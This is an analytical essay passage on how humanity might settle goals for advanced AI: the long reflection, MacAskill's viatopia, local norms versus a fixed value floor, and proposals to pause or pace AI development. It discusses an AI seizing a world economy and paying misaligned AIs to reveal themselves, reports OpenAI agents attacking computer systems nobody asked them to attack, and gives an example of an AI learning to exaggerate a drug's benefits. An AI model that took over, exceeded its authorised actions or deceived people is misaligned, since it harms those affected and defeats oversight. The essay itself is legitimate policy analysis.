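An AI that asks before every action could still help people make a permanent mistake if they said yes too soon. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" to prevent this. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what to aim for before doing anything it couldn't undo. People would do this thinking themselves, whereas under coherent extrapolated volition an AI would predict where it would lead.

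The long reflection would delay steps like handing permanent control to an AI or dividing up other galaxies, but it wouldn't have to delay curing diseases or ending poverty, since neither commits humanity to a particular future. It assumes that survival comes first, that more thought tends to improve people's values, and that the improvement is worth the wait. Someone who already feels certain about what the future should be, perhaps for religious reasons, might reject the last two assumptions.

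MacAskill's more recent idea, "viatopia", is less tied to a single long period of thought. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he describes it as a way station, a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. He contrasts it with the approaches of utopians, who aim directly at an ideal society, and "protopians", who fix obvious problems one at a time. He argues that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian because nobody yet knows what the ideal is, and that protopians may overlook a threat that ends everything.

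MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which established a way of making decisions and left room for experiments. But a procedure can also make an outcome permanent. In 1787 the convention gave every state an equal vote in the Senate to get small states to join. The constitution forbids taking that equal vote from a state without its consent, so residents of small states still have extra weight, and the states that benefit would have to agree to end the arrangement.

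While the goals remain unsettled, somebody would have to keep humanity's options open. MacAskill wants power to be widely spread, because any one ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting, and would hear too little criticism to correct them. He grants that the opposite view isn't insane, since a few powerful actors might be better able to stop everyone else if many groups could build a dangerous superintelligence or a devastating biological weapon. Spreading power makes it harder for one group to close off everyone's options, but it also lets more groups do so by accident or on purpose.

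Forethought, where MacAskill works, has explored a middle course in which a coalition of mostly democratic countries builds superintelligence. MacAskill presents it mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone. For example, if each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. The members would also share an interest in giving their AI a constitution that stopped it from helping any of their leaders seize power.

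The chances wouldn't really be independent, because leaders in all five countries could exploit the same technology. Wiblin's more basic objection is that the coalition would have to shut down its competitors to stay in the lead, which looks a lot like the power grab it is supposed to prevent. MacAskill agrees that there is a huge tension. The coalition would also leave out most of the world's people, including everyone in China, so it could hardly claim their consent to decide which futures stayed available.

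An AI with the wrong goals could also take options away. MacAskill suggests a way to proceed even if people have made a mistake in setting the AI's goals. They would train AIs to prefer a modest certain gain to a gamble, then offer to pay them for cooperating or for revealing that they are misaligned. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it would accept no less than about $500 trillion to give up the attempt. A sufficiently cautious AI would settle for far less. However, no court would currently enforce such a contract, and the AI couldn't easily tell a real offer from a test. The training might also fail to make the AI cautious, just as it had failed to give it the right goals.

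An institution that kept humanity's options open would need enough power to stop any country or company from taking an irreversible step for as long as the reflection lasted. It would also have to decide which options mattered, because it couldn't preserve all of them. For example, once people create AIs with interests of their own, they can return to a world without such AIs only by destroying them. Most people might consent to a temporary ban on permanent decisions more readily than to any final goal. But the institution would have to renew that consent regularly, or the ban could become permanent.

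### Local norms and a fixed floor

People might never agree, even after reflection. Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers should expect lasting disagreement and manage it through local norms, rather than look for one set of values for everyone. An AI tutor in a Catholic school could then discuss marriage differently from one in a secular school, without the two schools having to agree.

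Letting each community set its own norms for its AI would remove much of the pressure to settle humanity's goals, and people already handle many disagreements this way. Someone still has to decide where one community ends and another begins. A pupil at a Catholic school may disagree with the parents and teachers who chose its norms, and she can't easily leave. Local norms also fail when the effects spread beyond the community. If one community allows its AI to help people design dangerous viruses, its neighbours can't protect themselves by having a stricter rule.

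One response is to set limits that no community can override. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a fixed floor with variation above it. The AI's objective would be competence, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would be constraints on how it does so. If it couldn't meet all three, it would refuse. Above the floor, they distinguish two kinds of variation:

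- The AI can adapt its manner and fill in missing context, such as the date format or which country's law applies to a contract.
- It can adapt its advice where reasonable people differ, for example on how much elderly parents should rely on their children.

The AI couldn't help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery was normal. It could write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't make up a satisfied customer.

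Treating honesty as a constraint has an advantage over simply telling an AI to produce good outcomes, which can reward lying. If exaggerating a drug's benefits made patients more likely to take it, an AI judged only on their health would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan rule out such lies even if people would approve of them on reflection, whereas an AI following coherent extrapolated volition would tell them if it predicted that approval.

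They argue that a floor is necessary because many widespread values are harmful. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is a belief about how services work, and people who hold it may hate that they work this way. Their figures on the physical punishment of children are more relevant. About 30% of adults worldwide think parents have to use it to raise a child properly, and an AI that matched local opinion would sometimes have to agree with them.

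But the proposed floor doesn't clearly exclude that case either. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so an AI could give a parent accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to do it. The competence requirement might rule out this advice, because hitting children harms their development, but Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines how to measure competence. If the parent wanted only immediate obedience, the advice might count as competent. To exclude it, the floor would need a further principle about children's interests, and people disagree about such principles.

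Lawfulness has a similar gap. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as rules that apply predictably to everyone, but add that particular laws may still be unjust. They also concede that how strictly an AI enforces the floor has to depend partly on what users will tolerate, since people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch.

Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that their floor is a product of Western culture by saying that each part can be tested without relying on what a population prefers. For instance, researchers can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens, or check whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. This is a good argument that accuracy and honesty can be measured. It doesn't establish that they should take priority when they conflict with loyalty or kindness, which is a judgement about values.

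Under the floor proposal, developers would publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. The proposal says no new institution is needed, because benchmarks, auditors and safety institutes already do much of the work. In practice, the companies and the experts who test their models would make the final decision. People could object, as they can to OpenAI's specification, but they would have no vote.

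Minimum standards such as accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are more useful for a chatbot than for a system that shapes everyone's future. An AI that meets them could still carry out one company's plan for a world without work. Kazeev and Phan let choices such as growth versus conservation vary locally, but countries share an atmosphere, so they can't each have the climate they prefer.

### Slowing down

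More time would help with any of these approaches if someone used it to find out what people want. The main proposals for stopping or slowing AI differ a good deal on this.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

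The statement gives the public a veto, which few other proposals do. In a poll reported by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a later campaign statement, 69% of respondents supported a prohibition on these terms and 9% opposed it. But the earlier statement is only one sentence long and doesn't specify how to measure public support, which countries to survey or how large a majority would be enough. Its condition also depends on whether people accept superintelligence, a narrower question than what they want from it. People couldn't answer sensibly without being told what the system was going to do, so the condition could force developers to propose a goal and defend it in public, though the developers would still write the first draft.

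The international ban that MIRI calls for in *If Anyone Builds It* would postpone the question of goals, so it requires less consensus than any other proposal here. It would give people time to deliberate, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for organising the deliberation. Governments would face the question again as soon as they considered lifting the ban, and a country that expected to dislike the answer would have a reason to keep the ban or violate it.

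The heads of AI companies mostly want to go slower without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate.

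Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the most advanced development. None of the five is about finding out what people want. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

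Under the proposed speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Lifland expects would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because research continued, though he thinks this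 estimate is slightly too low.

These forecasts are very uncertain, but the delays would have to be many times longer to change what the public could do. Two extra months would allow several surveys and perhaps one hurried assembly, whereas officials took many years to consult people and agree on a formula for allocating kidneys.

Critics want much more time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of models would total only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if its rivals don't. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan partly answers Amodei's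 worry about authoritarian states, because a verified agreement would slow them too, but it depends on an agreement that nobody has reached yet.

Who controls the pace also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has less to lose from rules that hold everybody back, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Amodei does want legislation and outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains more broadly that most AI companies know people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better plan and talk vaguely about doing something democratic.

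Amodei's framework could easily include a more definite plan. The agency that can extend a waiting period could also be required to consult the public during it. It could ask which decisions the new model should never make, publish the answers, and require the developer to respond before the wait ended. If the answers showed that people needed longer to decide, the agency could use its existing power to extend the wait.
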